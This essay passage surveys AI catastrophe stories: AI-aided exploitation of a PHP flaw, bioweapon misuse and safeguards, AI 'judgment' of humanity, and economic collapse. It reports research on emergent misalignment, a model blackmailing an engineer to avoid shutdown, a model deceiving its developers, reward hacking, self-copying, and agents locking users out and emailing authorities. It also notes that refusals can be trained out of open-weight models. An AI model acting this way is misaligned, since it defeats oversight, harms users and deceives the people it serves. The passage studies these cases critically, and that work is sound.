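More serious attacks soon came to light. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one security firm had seen at least six successful exploitations by October 29. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24. They did little with 22 of these beyond leaving themselves a way back in, and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with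 the US government. They had to combine the PHP attack with a second flaw to gain full control of a firewall.

The next day, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular website software. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

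The answer depends partly on why so few attacks worked. Many had to be tailored to the particular system, and rapid patching may have protected other systems. But SC Media UK also reported that the security company Trail of Bits had built an attack and kept it private, and that its chief executive said it worked reliably against standard configurations. If he was right, the flaws were more dangerous than the number of break-ins suggests, and the outcome depended partly on who first had the skill to exploit them. The case is still evidence against the fear that AI would turn a newly found flaw into a worldwide disaster within days, but it is much weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could do to a short list of targets.

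### When does AI favour defenders?

AI can find software flaws for both defenders and attackers. Defenders do best when they find a flaw first, keep it secret until a patch is ready and can install the patch everywhere quickly. They lose some of this advantage when they publish the patch, because attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was.

AI that writes patches faster will not help much if nobody installs them, and installation is often the slow part. If 95% of 20 million vulnerable servers got a patch within a week, a million would still be open to attack, which is plenty for a criminal who does not need a particular victim. Many servers were already running outdated versions of PHP before October, and manufacturers no longer update some older devices.

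Attackers who want to cause a catastrophe have a harder job than thieves because they need to damage many important systems at once and keep them from recovering. Each well-protected hospital or power company therefore reduces the harm. Backups and manual controls help even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

Defenders are in a worse position in biology. Engineers can copy a software patch to millions of computers in minutes, but health workers have to inject a vaccine one person at a time, after it has been tested, manufactured and distributed. AI may shorten the design stage, but the rest depends on factories, clinics and public trust. Disease surveillance also needs staff, and Transformer reports that the US government laid off nearly a quarter of the Department of Health and Human Services in 2025, which weakened the defence.

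### Restricting access, and ways around it

A model can refuse a dangerous request only if it detects the danger. The answers to many biology questions are useful for both medicine and weapons. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting such information despite the models' safeguards.

Anthropic therefore varies how much help people get. Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, has safeguards that automatically pass higher-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which it reserved for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company still limits the latest version to organisations it has vetted, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains.

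This lets defenders use stronger tools than the public can, which might have helped in a case like PHP2Shell. Like any membership scheme, it can fail if a vetted organisation employs a would-be killer or a thief steals an employee's login. The public version's filters can also miss a harmful question that looks like ordinary research, and if Anthropic makes them stricter, they will turn away more real researchers.

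None of these controls works on a model with open weights once people have downloaded it. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, no company monitors their conversations, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many specialised tools for biological design are already open. Research by the think tank RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, cited by Transformer, found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available, so developers were evidently not holding back the riskier ones.

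Attackers can also use several AI tools. Dream found signs that the group behind the firewall campaign had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It is unclear how much any of them contributed, but losing access to one would still have left the others. Restrictions on the best models may mainly delay attackers. If an equally capable open-weight model appears a year later, the restriction was useful only if defenders used that year to prepare.

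Suppliers of synthetic DNA provide a separate checkpoint, because even a killer with perfect instructions needs physical materials. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and ask the customer to explain a match. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no model could reliably design usable DNA that also escaped this kind of screening. But in February 2026, as Transformer pointed out, no US law required suppliers to screen orders, so an attacker could have looked for one that didn't.

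Götting prefers to combine several imperfect defences. Suppose a model's refusals, a supplier's screening and a police investigation each independently stop 80% of attackers. Only 0.2³, or 0.8%, get past all three. An attacker who downloads a model with no refusals faces only the other two defences and has a 0.2², or 4%, chance of getting past both. In this example, open weights make an attacker five times as likely to get through, but the remaining defences still stop 96% of attempts.

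David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggests that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data, although this would make their models less useful to medical researchers. An open-weight model trained this way would be harder to misuse than one that has only been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a user could still give it the missing texts.

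### Practical skill and the sceptics

Many people who doubt the disregard story accept misuse as a threat model. It does not require predicting an AI's goals, and most of the steps have already happened separately. People have attempted mass murder with chemical and biological weapons, states have run weapons programmes, and attackers have used newly found software flaws to break into systems. The newer part is the help AI gives attackers, which researchers can measure in experiments with volunteers. AI companies have also publicly committed to reducing the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. People can agree that misuse deserves attention and defences without thinking that an attack is likely or that a pathogen could kill everyone.

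Sceptics have heard similar warnings before. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists among the field's "myths". It quotes a 2008 article that imagined a world in which "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms in a garage. The long absence of garage-made epidemics supports the sceptics. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni says he thinks people still fixate on AI-made pandemics and neglect more obvious threats.

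Their best argument is about *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A cook can follow a recipe and still ruin the sauce, and much laboratory work is like that. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the argument in one respect, since about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks even though they could use any instructions on the internet.

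But the same trial also gives sceptics a reason to be careful, because experts misjudged which skills would stop an amateur. They had thought that growing cells would be difficult for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The DNA and virus tasks proved harder than expected. Götting also suspects that some of what people call tacit knowledge consists of many small facts that people can remember only after years of experience. An AI could supply those facts, though not the manual skill.

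GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers individuals or very small groups who try to engineer a virus that causes an epidemic, and finds that three technical barriers currently make success very unlikely. One is the difficulty of identifying a virus with epidemic potential. For each barrier, the report proposes capabilities that would indicate that AI was starting to remove it. Sceptics and worriers could agree on these thresholds in advance, which would make their disagreement more precise.

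Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A resentful virologist with a university post would already have the practical skills that a beginner lacks, and might need AI only for the parts outside their specialty. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their trial didn't measure how much AI would help an expert.

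## Might an AI decide that humans deserve to die?

In the misuse story, the AI only helps a person who wants to kill, whereas in the judgment story the AI itself wants to kill, without anyone asking it to. Films often tell the judgment story, but they don't distinguish between three different reasons an AI might have for turning on people.

### Punishment, self-defence and protection

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the AI Ultron condemns humanity because he thinks people have had their chance. When an ally asks what will happen if they fail to improve, Ultron tells him to ask Noah, a reference to the biblical flood that God sent to punish humanity.

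In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), an American military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to switch it off. It responds by starting a nuclear war. Despite the film's title, Skynet kills people because they threaten it, not because it has decided that they deserve to die.

In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer called VIKI is responsible for keeping people safe. It sees that they fight wars and poison their own planet, so it decides that robots must take charge, even if some people die. VIKI's evidence against humanity is much the same as Ultron's, but it wants humanity to survive, so its plan would end in disempowerment rather than extinction.

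Each motive calls for a different safeguard. An AI that didn't mind being switched off would have no reason to act like Skynet, but it could still act like Ultron or VIKI. Making an AI care more about people would make it less likely to act like Ultron, but might make it more likely to act like VIKI.

Skynet's motive, self-preservation, has the most theory behind it, because staying switched on is useful for so many goals. The popular evidence for it is weaker. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes a July 2025 lecture in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. Transcripts of the experiment show that researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost", and that a planted email explained how it might copy itself. Hinton defended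 his claim with the usual argument that staying switched on helps an AI achieve its other goals.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist quoted in the same article, thinks an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. He may be right, but an AI that didn't care about surviving could still block its own shutdown to finish a task, and that would be just as much of a problem for its operators.

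### A judge from another planet

The judge in these stories sometimes comes from another planet. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien named Klaatu lands in Washington with a robot named Gort. He explains that other planets have given robots the power to punish aggression, and that the robots will destroy the Earth if its people take their wars into space. The robots would be enforcing a law that Klaatu's people wrote. His speech warns about future conduct, which makes it closer to nuclear deterrence than to a verdict on human history. In the 2008 remake, Klaatu comes to save the Earth from the people who are ruining it, and the verdict is nearly final when he arrives.

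In the essay *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies places the 1951 film first in a long series about uncontrolled science, followed by *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*. Lewis thinks fear of AI grew out of fear of nuclear war and is baseless. He may well be right about the origin, but the origin of a fear is little evidence of whether it is justified. He accepts that nuclear weapons put humanity at risk, so the first film in his series was about a real danger.

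In later films, the judge is made on Earth. In Avengers: Age of Ultron, Tony Stark builds the machine that condemns him and everyone else. This changes where the moral standard comes from. Klaatu brings his from another civilisation, whereas an AI that has learned from human writing would judge people largely by their own complaints about one another.

### What a death sentence would take

To kill humanity as a punishment, an AI must have a moral standard, judge that humanity as a whole has fallen short of it, believe that this failure makes killing permissible, and have the power to kill.

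Current models already have something like a moral standard, though it differs between models. Anthropic describes a study in which researchers asked models from four companies more than 300,000 questions about conflicts between values. Each model had its own pattern of priorities.

An AI could easily judge humanity harshly, since many people believe that humans have treated animals or the planet appallingly. The claim that every human deserves to die is harder to defend, because it includes infants and the victims of the crimes in question.

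The least likely part of this story is that the AI would believe its verdict on humanity permits killing. Many vegetarians think factory farming is a moral disaster, but hardly any think it would be right to kill farmers. The writing that models learn from contains far more condemnation of humanity than calls to exterminate it. A model that learned its moral standard from this writing would normally learn the limits on punishment too.

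An AI that wanted revenge would face the same obstacles to gaining power as one that wanted to make paperclips: security measures, suspicious engineers and a shortage of factories. Every doubt about the last step of the disregard story therefore applies here too.

### Why most researchers look elsewhere

Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe mostly ignore hostility, because an AI could be just as dangerous without it. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question because it suggests that people are safe as long as machines have no feelings, and it gives engineers nothing to examine. They would rather ask what a system is pursuing, what actions it can take and whether anyone can intervene.

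This is good advice for setting priorities, but it doesn't show that a hostile AI is impossible. Smoking causes lung cancer even though people can get it without smoking. Sienicki and Sienicki say only that malevolence is unnecessary to "some mechanisms" of dangerous behaviour.

The disregard story allows for a hostile AI, because a capable system could have the goal of punishing people. The usual argument that this goal is unlikely is that many goals could bring an AI into conflict with people over resources, while very few concern people's guilt. But models learn from human writing, which is full of anger, revenge and people who believe they are doing right. That makes human motives, including the ugly ones, more likely in these models than in a machine with goals picked at random.

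### Killing everyone out of kindness

A moral principle that sounds humane could justify killing everyone. In 1945, the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that relieving suffering has a stronger moral claim than increasing happiness. The extreme version of this idea is *negative utilitarianism*, the view that only minimizing suffering matters. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that, under this view, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it.

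Suppose each of 8 billion people has 90 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering still to come. Ordinary utilitarianism subtracts the suffering from the happiness, so the total is 8 billion × (90 − 10) = 640 billion, which is better than an empty world's total of zero. Strict negative utilitarianism counts only the suffering, so the total is minus 80 billion and the empty world is better. That would still be true if everyone were a hundred times happier, or if the only suffering left were one toothache per person.

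Milder versions give happiness some weight. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, each life in the example is worth 90 − 10w, and painless extinction ranks above survival once w is more than 9.

Defenders of negative utilitarianism can add a rule against killing, or treat the principle as advice for governments rather than a complete morality. They can also reply that any real attempt would probably go wrong and leave the survivors in misery. Ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it could favour painlessly replacing people with happier beings. Smart meant his argument to discredit negative utilitarianism, and it works because almost everyone finds the conclusion absurd.

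The ruler in Smart's example kills people out of mercy, not because they deserve to die. His motive is benevolent, like VIKI's, but the outcome is worse. The example would matter for AI if a powerful system pursued only one moral formula. Developers don't build language models that way. But if somebody did, a reviewer would be more likely to approve the goal "minimise suffering" than "maximise paperclips", and the first could lead more directly to killing people.

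### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which also describes the disturbed loner, contains a short version of the judgment story. Amodei suggests that models might take moral ideas from their reading to extremes. A model might conclude, for example, that it would be "justifiable to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals", or because people have wiped out some species. He also suggests that science fiction about AI rebellions could shape models' expectations of themselves and so lead them to rebel. Or a model might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

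Only the example about animals involves a judgment. A model that copied a rebellion from a novel might have no complaint against anyone.

Amodei does not predict any of this, and he writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". He also rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable or even probable "from first principles". He argues that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these will be coherent and lasting, that some of the lasting ones will be destructive, and that more capable models can do more damage. This is plausible, but a strange opinion is still far from a plan that survives months of work and opposition.

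Amodei cites laboratory examples of models acting on moral judgments. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions because, Amodei says, it believed it should work against evil people. Here a model judged a particular group by a moral standard and treated that judgment as permission to lie, though not to kill. The researchers had supplied the evidence for the judgment.

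In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help the researchers understand the tasks. Cheating then no longer implied anything about Claude's character, so the other bad behaviour stopped. Amodei says the experiment used real production training environments, so it is harder to dismiss as a trap.

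### Models that report their users

A milder way for a model to act on a moral judgment is to report its users. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described tests in which the model came across evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, such as faked drug trial results. When it had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative, it often locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the authorities.

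*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested a range of models with staged misconduct and found that how often they reported it varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when told to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or they had more obvious alternatives to reporting.

These models judged their users against a standard and then acted against them, though nobody had asked the models to report anyone. But an AI that writes to a regulator leaves the punishment to a human institution, which Ultron would not do. The more immediate danger is that the model's judgment of the user is wrong.

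Suppose a model looks through the files of a million companies, of which 1,000 are committing fraud. It reports 90% of the guilty companies and 1% of the innocent ones. That makes 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones, so about 92% of the reports are false. A model that looked at one folder of documents would also know much less about the context than an employee who had worked at the company for years.

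### Hostility from bad code

Training can make a model hostile even when it has nobody to judge. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

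Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced this result and looked for its cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they found that training a model on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or other subjects had the same effect as training it on bad code. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

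Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. They used a tool that splits this activity into about 2.1 million *features*, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became much more active after the bad training. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models give fewer of them. Some reasoning models wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing a "bad boy".

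This suggests that the model had already learned from its training text what a villain sounds like, and that the bad examples made it more likely to imitate one. It hadn't considered human history and condemned humans for it. The effect was also easy to remove. In the model that had learned insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely.

Domingues and colleagues measured hostility to humans separately from seven other kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and calculated

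shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model gives the bad response every time. For example, if anti-human answers rose from 10% to 55%, the shift would be 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the measured shifts in anti-human sentiment ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.462 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models had very low scores, which is encouraging, although Qwen's may be low because the training method had less effect on its unusual design.

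Researchers disagree about how much these numbers mean. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated prompts. But an AI usually marks the answers, and the results depend heavily on its settings. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, marked the same set of answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on unpopular tastes in art and design, which are odd but harmless, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Unusual training of any kind may therefore produce some of what looks like malice.

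The effect is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the apparent speed of recovery depended largely on the length of the training answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned. Developers normally train on mixed data, so one bad batch of code is unlikely to give them a model that hates humanity. Emergent misalignment is better evidence that a model contains hostile characters than that one of them will take over the model by accident.

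### Do stories about evil AI make AI worse?

If models can imitate villains from their training text, films and novels in which AI destroys humanity might help bring about what they describe. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. For some models, the researchers added millions of artificial news articles, research papers, stories and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the training text.

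The models then answered thousands of questions in the role of an AI assistant. Each question had them choose between a good action and a bad one, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one secretly loyal to the AI itself. Only some of the questions closely matched the situations in the added texts.

| What the model had read about AI | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
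|---|---|---|
| The usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| The usual text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| The usual text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI made the models behave worse. But extra texts about bad AIs did little further harm, and none on questions that didn't match the texts, while texts about good AIs helped a lot. This benefit lasted after all the models had gone through the same safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra texts about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. The model trained on extra texts about bad AIs also ended up behaving better than the one trained on the usual text, perhaps because safety training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned clearly.

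The models were small and chose between two written options, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do. The study is still good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that each new film about a killer AI makes real AI more dangerous.

Anthropic has found a similar effect in its own, much larger models. In a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any tasks in which it used tools. They think that when the model faced a dramatic situation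 as an agent, it treated the prompt as the beginning of a story and behaved as AIs in stories do.

One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced misconduct in the tests even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

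The fact that good stories help doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the cause when they removed AI-related text, but their filter took out news and research along with the fiction. Nobody has yet measured how much of the problem comes from fiction about hostile AI.

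Another result from Kutasov and colleagues is relevant to Amodei's fear about moral ideas. They first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI simply resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well.

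So in these experiments, more moral reasoning made the model behave better. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, all of them wrong by ordinary moral standards. They didn't include the case Amodei describes, in which there is a clever argument for doing something monstrous.

### Do hostile words predict hostile acts?

Most of this evidence is text generated by models, and a model that produces a call for the end of humanity in a chat has not hurt anyone. Whether such text is a warning sign depends on how closely it matches what the model would do.

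There is some evidence that models' stated intentions match their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that, after bad training, became more harmful, stated harmful intentions more often and rated themselves as more harmful. All three measures fell after corrective training. In the smaller versions, however, the stated intentions improved more than the behaviour did, so a model could state harmless intentions while still giving harmful answers. The behaviour measured was also mostly text, which is very different from attacking a power station.

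Models' words are less reliable when they have to make a choice with consequences, even in a simple game. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), pairs of AI agents exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. In one game, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed cooperating and then exploited a partner that had kept the agreement. In a third, Claude described mutual exploitation as cooperation, which looks more like confusion than deceit. These exchanges were selected, so they do not show how often models break their promises. But if models can fail to act on friendly statements, they may also fail to act on hostile ones.

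Sceptics think much of the alarming talk is role-play. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model may produce the same threatening sentence because it is following an ambiguous instruction, because it is finishing a story or because it really has a harmful goal. They want researchers to run control experiments that could separate these explanations before drawing conclusions about what a model intends.

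But a model that is only playing a part may still do damage if it has real tools. Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that AI systems want anything, told Quanta Magazine that a system with control of someone's money "could still have catastrophic effects", even if it was only acting a role. A model playing a villain in a chat window is harmless because it can only write, but with control of a company's servers it could do what the villain would do.

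An AI can also do harm without saying anything hostile. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and expressed hardly any ill will towards the company. Wang and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more likely to deceive people and sabotage their oversight of it, but it did not become broadly malicious in conversation, so someone listening for threats against humanity would have missed the change.

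## Could AI cause an economic collapse?

In the economic story, AI systems don't have to cheat, lie or break into anything. They do the work their owners bought them for, and the damage comes through wages, prices and debts. People who expect AI to cause a collapse usually have one of three mechanisms in mind:

- **A spending collapse.** Companies replace workers, the workers lose their wages, and the companies then lose customers.
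- **Financial contagion.** Automated traders or lenders react to a shock in the same way at the same time, which spreads it through the financial system.
- **An investment bust.** Companies spend too much on data centres and chips, the profits don't arrive, and the losses spread to suppliers, lenders and shareholders.

A spending collapse requires AI that can replace a very large number of people, while an investment bust usually begins when AI earns less than investors had hoped. Evidence for one is therefore often evidence against the other. Contagion depends more on how many institutions rely on AI for the same decisions than on how good the AI is.

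### How lost wages could become lost sales

Citrini's memo from 2028 describes a spending collapse that turns into a financial crisis. The losses hit mortgages and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), as Albrecht (2026) notes in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. Some companies in the scenario also lose business to AI agents that shop and pay on their customers' behalf. These agents could dismantle established business models in software, finance and property, according to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026).

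The underlying idea is that one person's spending is another person's income (Axios, *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*, 2026). Suppose an economy has an annual income of $100. Workers earn $60 of it (a labour share of 60%), and the owners of companies and other property receive $40. Companies then use AI to cut the wage bill by 10%, produce as much as before and keep the savings. That moves $6, or 6% of national income, from workers to owners. In this example, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40 cents.

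| | Change in income | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | −$6.00 | −$5.40 |
| Owners | +$6.00 | +$2.40 |
| Everyone | $0 | −$3.00 |

Total income hasn't changed yet, but spending has fallen by 3% of it, because the money has moved to people who save more.

That missing $3 would have been somebody's pay or profit. If people spend 50 cents less for every dollar of income they lose, spending falls by another $1.50, then 75 cents, and so on. Including the original $3, the total fall is $6.

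Each round is smaller than the one before, so this part of the process stops by itself. Citrini's claim that there is "no natural brake" depends on companies responding to falling sales by automating even more. In the example, moving $6 away from workers eventually costs companies $6 in sales, so the spiral gets worse only if each dollar of lost sales leads companies to cut more than a dollar of wages through automation. Some companies might do that for a while, but falling sales also leave them with less money to spend on automation.

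### What could fill the gap

Several things could make up for the missing $3, alone or together:

- **Lower prices.** If competition makes companies pass half of their $6 savings on to customers, everyone's money buys more. Assuming that customers benefit in proportion to what they buy, the gap in real spending shrinks to about $1.80.
- **Investment.** People in the example save $3 more than before. If companies borrow that money to build factories, houses or power stations, the gap disappears. Buying existing shares with it wouldn't have the same effect.
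- **Transfers.** A government could tax owners and pay workers, but each dollar it moves raises spending by only 50 cents. It would have to move the whole $6. If it borrowed the money instead, payments of about $3.33 to workers would be enough.
- **Monetary policy.** A central bank could cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper for companies to invest and for families to buy homes. This works less well if rates are already near zero, and people who have just lost their jobs may not be able to borrow at any rate.

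Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, cited some of these offsets in its reply to Citrini, arguing that lower prices, wider profit margins and reinvestment would make up for the lost wages, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing would slow the decline, but the outcome still depends on the size of each offset. Lower prices can even hurt people in debt, who owe the same number of dollars while their wages fall.

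*Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) reports that other economists appealed to history, arguing that productivity booms have fuelled growth rather than ended it. Britain's industrial revolution partly supports them. Output per worker grew much faster than wages for decades, a period historians call Engels' pause, and demand didn't collapse. But the changes in Citrini's scenario happen in about two years. If the wage bill fell by 10% over 20 years, other spending would need to grow only slightly each year to replace the lost wages. Over two years, companies might not find enough worthwhile projects in time, and parliaments might not have agreed on the tax bill.

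The memo's most famous phrase, "Ghost GDP", is also a problem, because an economy can't keep growing for years while total demand is collapsing. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) explains the phrase as output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the people who used to earn it. Companies soon stop making things they can't sell, so if output keeps rising, somebody is buying it, perhaps the owners, other companies or the government. An economy might still grow for years while most people lose their influence over it.

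### When automated traders all sell together

The 2010 flash crash is the usual example of automated systems spreading a shock. In a joint report that September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that an investment fund had used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund had set the algorithm to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

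High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. The exchange's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many of the programs that traded them had stopped as a precaution, leaving so few buyers that some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny in the next few minutes. Buyers then returned, and prices mostly recovered within the hour. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market. Researchers still disagree about how much each seller contributed, but it is clear that programs following individually sensible rules combined to produce an absurd result.

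The crash did little lasting damage because it was over before it could bankrupt many people. A shock is harder to stop when investors have borrowed heavily. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, bought with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of its own. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least a tenth of its holdings. If the shares fall by 2%, they are worth $98, and only $8 of that is the fund's own money. The fund has to sell $18 of shares to repay debt, which brings its holdings down to $80. A $2 loss has led to an $18 sale, which lowers the price of the shares for every other fund that holds them.

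Shared AI models could make such losses more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose each of five lenders has a one-in-ten chance of badly misjudging a certain type of loan. If their models make mistakes independently, the chance that all five get it wrong is one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same model, the chance is one in ten. The average number of lenders that make the mistake is the same in both cases, but a financial system can cope with one failed lender much more easily than with five.

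Citrini's memo has a chapter on this danger called "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets", according to the contents list of an audio version from Askwho Casts AI. Mortgage lenders normally assume that their borrowers will lose their jobs at different times and for different reasons. In the scenario, AI takes away the incomes of many reliable borrowers at once. Pausing trading, which can end a flash crash, would not help them pay their mortgages.

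*The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* notes that IBM's shares fell by about 13% on the Monday after the memo came out. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares investors' reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Share prices move for many reasons, so it's hard to know how much of IBM's fall the memo caused. Even if it caused all of it, that would be evidence that investors were nervous, not that the scenario could happen.

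### If the AI boom ends badly

A collapse in AI investment could cause a recession even if AI replaced almost no workers. *Frozen job ladder*, an analysis by the Canadian bank RBC, describes business investment in AI infrastructure as still accelerating. The Globe and Mail warns that US growth and rich households' spending both depend on AI investment.

Suppose AI investment makes up 2% of national income and then halves. Builders and equipment makers lose orders worth 1% of national income, although some of those losses fall on foreign suppliers. If shares worth twice the national income also fall by 25%, their owners lose wealth equal to half a year's national income. If owners spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar lost, spending falls by another 1.5% of national income. The total of 2.5% is close to the 3% in the wage example.

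The technology can succeed and still ruin its investors. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell, and many went bankrupt. Other companies later used the cable to carry internet traffic. AI companies could likewise build something very useful but compete so hard on price that they never recover their costs.

How far a bust spreads depends largely on debt. When the dot-com boom ended, the Nasdaq, an index full of technology companies, fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, but US unemployment peaked at only 6.3%. Shareholders took most of the losses. In the crisis that began in 2007, the losses fell on heavily indebted homeowners and banks, and unemployment reached 10%. A bust in AI would be more dangerous if banks, insurers and pension funds had lent much of the money for the data centres.

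### What has happened to jobs so far

In Citrini's scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% in June 2028. In September 2026, the actual rate was 4.2%, although employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). The unemployment rate alone shows little sign of a collapse, so researchers have looked for signs in hiring.

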